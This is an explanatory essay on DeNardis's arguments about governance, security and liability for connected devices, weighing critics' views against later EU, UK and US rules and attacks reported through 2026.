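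Raymond and DeNardis explain in more detail who should do what. They compare Internet governance to nested clubs. Everyone online belongs to the club of all Internet users, a national club and the club of a particular service provider, each with its own rules. Most clubs have to accept technical standards and terms of service written by a small number of companies and largely Western experts. Connected objects add new members with little experience of Internet governance, such as water utilities, appliance makers and city transit agencies.

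Raymond and DeNardis expect makers of connected objects to receive demands from any country where people use their products. Such demands once fell mainly on large online companies. In 2016, for example, Brazil arrested Facebook's top executive in Latin America to force the company to disclose data for a criminal investigation. Changing a product to comply can also be expensive, because a company can rewrite an app quickly but may have to redesign a device to remove its microphone.

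They accept that some rules have to be made from the bottom up, but expect governments to insist on leading where economic policy or national security is involved. This also worries them, because they think almost any product with a connected sensor could count as critical infrastructure, which would give governments a security excuse to restrict trade or override privacy.

Raymond and DeNardis mainly recommend that existing international talks on cybersecurity deal with connected objects explicitly. The prospects for this were already poor. In 2018, a United Nations committee passed two competing resolutions on how states should behave in cyberspace, one led by the United States and the other by Russia and China. A statement by Southeast Asian governments the same year did not mention the Internet of Things. Raymond and DeNardis argue that no set of rules could solve the problem for good,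 so the talks are worth having even without an agreement.

They also wrote that the EU and the United States could influence products everywhere by setting conditions for access to their large markets, and this observation has held up better. The Data Act sets such a condition, since it applies to products sold in the EU wherever their makers are based. So far, the EU and the industry group that created Matter have done more about smart-home lock-in than the global talks have.

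The European rules may still change. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the Data Act and the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) shows the proposed changes to the Data Act line by line. EU member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

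Reports the next day emphasized different parts of that position. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), on the German site netzpolitik.org, described it as protecting trade secrets while weakening data protection. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, noted that the governments wanted to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. That definition determines which sensor readings from connected objects the privacy rules cover. The governments still had to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

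## Proposals on security and liability, and what followed

DeNardis calls the weak security of connected objects "a market failure, a political failure, and a technical failure" in a passage that Hill quotes. The market failure explains much of the political and technical failures.

### Why insecure devices sell

In the abstract of her security chapter, DeNardis blames weak security on market incentives that favor "rapid product introduction rather than strong security." Suppose two companies are developing a home security camera. One spends extra months testing the software, gives every camera its own password, and sets money aside for years of updates. The other skips all this, so it has lower costs, gets its camera into shops before Christmas, and wins the early customers.

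Shoppers can't easily correct this, because they can compare price and picture quality but can learn little from the box about the code inside. A careful company therefore has trouble charging more for its care.

Even shoppers who could tell which camera was more secure might buy the cheaper one, because the owner of an insecure device often suffers least from it. Most of Mirai's victims did not own the cameras used to attack them. DeNardis cites the security writer Bruce Schneier, who warns that people's safety online depends on devices that unknown companies sell "to consumers who don't care about your security."

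If this account is right, better advice to shoppers will not be enough, and someone has to make bad security more expensive for sellers. A text from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that governments are best placed to do this by setting strict security standards or making manufacturers pay for the harm their products cause. DeNardis's objection to voluntary self-regulation also applies, because companies do not always have their own reasons to invest in security.

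The technical failure is harder to separate from the market failure. In 2018 the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes the Internet's development, told policymakers that best practices and standards for connected objects were still emerging. That may excuse some mistakes, but not passwords such as "123456", which engineers could recognize as weak without a new standard.

### Attacks that cross between data and machinery

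DeNardis describes attacks that cross between the digital and the physical in both directions. In one, hackers got into a casino's network through its Wi-Fi-connected fish tank. O'Connor, who retells the story, finds it amusing but alarming. A casino has good reason to guard its computers, but its staff may not think of a fish tank as a computer.

The attacks on Ukraine's power grid went the other way, from office computers to machinery. In December 2015, intruders who had broken into three regional electricity companies took over the companies' control systems and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. The companies restored service by sending workers to close the breakers by hand. A utility that had removed its manual controls to save money would have had a much longer outage. A second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about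 an hour.

An attacker can carry out what DeNardis calls a "transductive" attack without breaking into a system, for example by warming the air around a thermometer. The reading is then accurate for the air touching the sensor but not for the rest of the room.

Digital certification can show which device sent a number and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the number is accurate. In her December 2020 essay, DeNardis worries that such checks could lend authority to climate data even when someone has tampered with the conditions being measured. She also mentions car emissions sensors installed to produce fake data. In that case the manufacturer may be the one cheating, so a rule that relies on manufacturers to certify their own products would not help.

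### Who should do what

The security chapter's abstract promises "baseline recommendations" for all stakeholders. The passages that Hill quotes and DeNardis's December 2020 essay divide the work roughly as follows:

- **Governments** should clarify who is liable when connected products fail, and plan for who is responsible for outages, security updates and reliability. They should not leave security to voluntary self-regulation.
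- **Companies** should provide strong security even where the market does not reward it.
- **Buyers and installers** should know a product's security and privacy policies.
- **Engineers** should protect sensors against physical manipulation as well as hacking.

Hill disagrees with DeNardis mainly about how much responsibility buyers should bear. He accepts that they have some, but points out that drivers check their tire pressure and aren't expected to check the engineering of their brakes, for which manufacturers are liable. The comparison fits households well, but DeNardis's position is stronger for large organizations, since a hospital that buys 500 infusion pumps can employ someone to question the maker and reject a bad answer.

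### Liability for devices and for content

DeNardis calls liability "an area in need of regulatory clarity." Suppose a connected heater starts a fire after an intruder changes its settings. The owner blames the manufacturer, which blames the intruder, the owner who ignored an update, or the supplier of a software component. While the law doesn't settle who is liable, each of them can hope that someone else will pay, and none has a strong reason to spend money on prevention.

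A separate question is whether intermediaries, such as social media platforms and web hosts, should be liable for what their users post. Since 1996, US law has mostly protected them from such lawsuits. DeNardis thinks ending this protection "would create a disincentive to innovation and risk." Hill replies that ending it might instead open up a market in which a few companies face too little competition.

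A 2018 change in American law supports DeNardis's position. Congress removed part of the legal protection for websites that facilitate prostitution or sex trafficking, and Craigslist closed its personal ads section rather than risk liability. A start-up with fewer lawyers would have had even more reason to withdraw. Hill could still be right about a law that made only the largest platforms liable, since that would give their smaller rivals an advantage. But his review does not propose that limit, and without it the cost of liability would probably protect the companies he wants to weaken.

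The same worry is weaker for devices, because a lock company designs its own lock and can test it before selling it, whereas a platform would have to check millions of posts it did not write. Liability would no doubt keep some connected products off the market, including some that are not ready to be sold.

### Secret flaws and back doors

Governments sometimes find software flaws and keep them secret for their own use, a practice called vulnerability stockpiling. An intelligence agency can use such a flaw to spy on an enemy or disrupt its systems until the manufacturer learns of it and fixes it. According to Hill, DeNardis outlines the debate over when governments should disclose flaws and cites the president of Microsoft, who wanted governments to agree not to stockpile them at all.

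Hill sees "little to be debated" and thinks governments should stop stockpiling flaws and report every one immediately. His best evidence is that attackers have already used malware that leaked from a US government stockpile. The best-known example is WannaCry, which spread around the world in May 2017 and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. A government that keeps a flaw secret leaves its own hospitals exposed to anyone else who finds it.

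WannaCry also shows the limits of disclosure, since many of the victims had not installed a fix that Microsoft had released two months earlier. Connected objects are often harder to update than office computers, so publishing a flaw in an old thermostat may help attackers more than owners. This is a reason to tell the manufacturer privately first, rather than to keep the flaw secret. A bigger difficulty for Hill is that no country could check whether the others had emptied their stockpiles. Even so, a country that depends heavily on connected machinery may be safer if it discloses flaws, even when others do not.

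A back door is a deliberate way around encryption, usually for the police. DeNardis asks how far governments should require back doors in connected objects, given the "enormous consequences" of security problems. Hill answers "never." DeNardis seems inclined to agree, since she writes that without encryption there would be no digital commerce and "no prospect whatsoever for private communications."

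In 2024, US officials found that hackers linked to China had broken into American telephone companies and copied information that police had requested under court orders. This supports Hill, because the intruders found valuable information to steal in a system built for lawful access. The danger is greater with machinery, because if the same keys protect a device's data and its commands, anyone who steals the police's copy of the keys may be able to operate the device as well as read its data.

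### What later laws require

Britain has dealt with the simplest technical failures. Since April 29, 2024, its product security regime has banned factory passwords that are easy to guess or the same on every unit, the weakness the Mirai botnet exploited. Companies must also publish a contact for people who find security flaws and tell buyers how long a product will receive updates, which lets shoppers compare products. But the rules set no minimum period, so a company may offer updates for only a very short time as long as it discloses this.

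The US Cyber Trust Mark is also meant to help shoppers, but it is voluntary. The FCC, the US communications regulator, created the label for wireless consumer products in *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024). It includes a QR code that leads to a public registry of security information. The program then stalled. Its first lead administrator, the testing company UL, withdrew in December 2025, partly because the FCC's chairman had raised concerns about UL's ties to China. The FCC named the ioXt Alliance as UL's replacement in April 2026.

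No product carries the label yet. As of October, Olivia Trusty, the commissioner in charge, hoped that labeled products would reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta 2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*). In November, the FCC was still asking for comments on the label's design and on what to do about products that break the rules (Geller 2026, *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*).

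The label also leaves liability unsettled. The FCC refused to protect participating companies from lawsuits or to override state law, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026). A company that displays the mark may take on some legal risk, because the mark is a public statement about its security.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does the most to change the incentive to sell early. From December 11, 2027, manufacturers will have to sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and handle new flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years. The careless camera company would then have to pay for most of what its competitor already does, or stay out of the European market. These requirements come close to what DeNardis asks of companies, and they are compulsory.

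One part of the Act has applied since September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an attacker exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents.

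The manufacturer files the report once, on a platform set up by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), the report goes to the manufacturer's national response team, to ENISA and to the teams in other countries where the product is available. Hill had regretted that DeNardis left ENISA out of her catalog of policy proposals, and the agency's new role suggests that his criticism was justified.

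The deadlines may be hard to meet. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State says many companies lack accurate lists of the software in their own products (quoted in The IT Nerd, 2026, *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU’s new vulnerability reporting mandates*). Such a company may not know for days whether a flaw affects it. If the rule forces companies to make these lists, the lists may prove as useful as the reports.

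The revised EU Product Liability Directive provides much of the clarity DeNardis called for. It covers products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. Injured people do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. A missing security update can count as a defect, and the manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by pointing out that a hacker exploited the flaw. In the heater example, the owner and a neighbor whose home burned would both have much better claims.

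The directive does less about the harm that Mirai caused. It covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses. Sony could not use it to recover the revenue it lost in the Dyn attack, and people who couldn't reach Twitter would get no compensation. Camera makers therefore face little liability under it when their devices are used to attack other people's websites. The security standards in the Cyber Resilience Act matter more for the victims of those attacks.

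Some of DeNardis's most alarming examples fall outside these product rules. The Cyber Trust Mark excludes medical devices, vehicles and industrial equipment, and the Cyber Resilience Act leaves medical devices and cars to separate legislation. Those products have their own safety regulators, and since 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration has required makers of new connected medical devices to submit a plan for dealing with security flaws.

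None of the four measures restricts stockpiling. The European reporting duty requires manufacturers to inform government bodies, but it does not oblige an intelligence agency to tell a manufacturer anything. The measures also do not prohibit back doors. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud backups from British users after the government reportedly demanded access. The measures also do little about a warmed sensor.

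### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

In a 2019 talk at Columbia, DeNardis warned that attacks a country could once have ignored might now "prevent a country from functioning," according to the Internet Governance Lab's account. Attackers have since reached physical systems several times, but the effects have been much smaller.

In April 2025, intruders opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, releasing water for about four hours. Norway's security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers. That December, attackers damaged control equipment at about 30 Polish wind and solar farms. Operators lost remote contact with the sites, but the farms kept producing electricity. Both attacks fit DeNardis's description of conflict through connected machinery, but neither injured anyone or cut off a public service.

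The clearest case of bodily harm followed an attack in June 2024, when criminals locked up the computers of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. A year later, one of the hospital trusts said that a long wait for a test result during the attack had contributed to a patient's death. This supports DeNardis's claim that outages can kill, although the harm came from delayed information rather than from a connected object.

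A possible attack in 2026 is closer to her examples. Nextgov reported in October that the Pentagon was investigating whether a cyberattack had caused military freezers to fail. DeNardis had written that cybersecurity "also protects food security," and a confirmed attack would support her, but freezers also break down for ordinary reasons. The same caution applies to that fall's technology outages across the United States, most of which officials attributed to technical faults, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

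On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI against organizations in several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. Critical infrastructure includes government and law enforcement as well as dams and power plants. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's term for AI, describes software that automates an intrusion from the first search for weak points to the theft of data. It lists activity such as guessing passwords and probing login pages, cloud accounts and personnel software.

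This is evidence that attacks are becoming faster and easier to run, but not that they are doing more physical damage. The attackers described in the warning had mostly stolen information. Stolen passwords could later give someone access to machinery, as the intrusions in Ukraine did, but DeNardis's forecast depends on attackers actually moving from office networks to equipment such as circuit breakers.

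The FBI recommends that organizations set their systems to automatically cut off compromised accounts and isolate affected machines, because people react too slowly. This is sensible for an office, where a false alarm means an hour without email. In a hospital or a waterworks, automatic isolation could stop the equipment the defenders are trying to protect, so operators there need a safe way to keep it running by hand.
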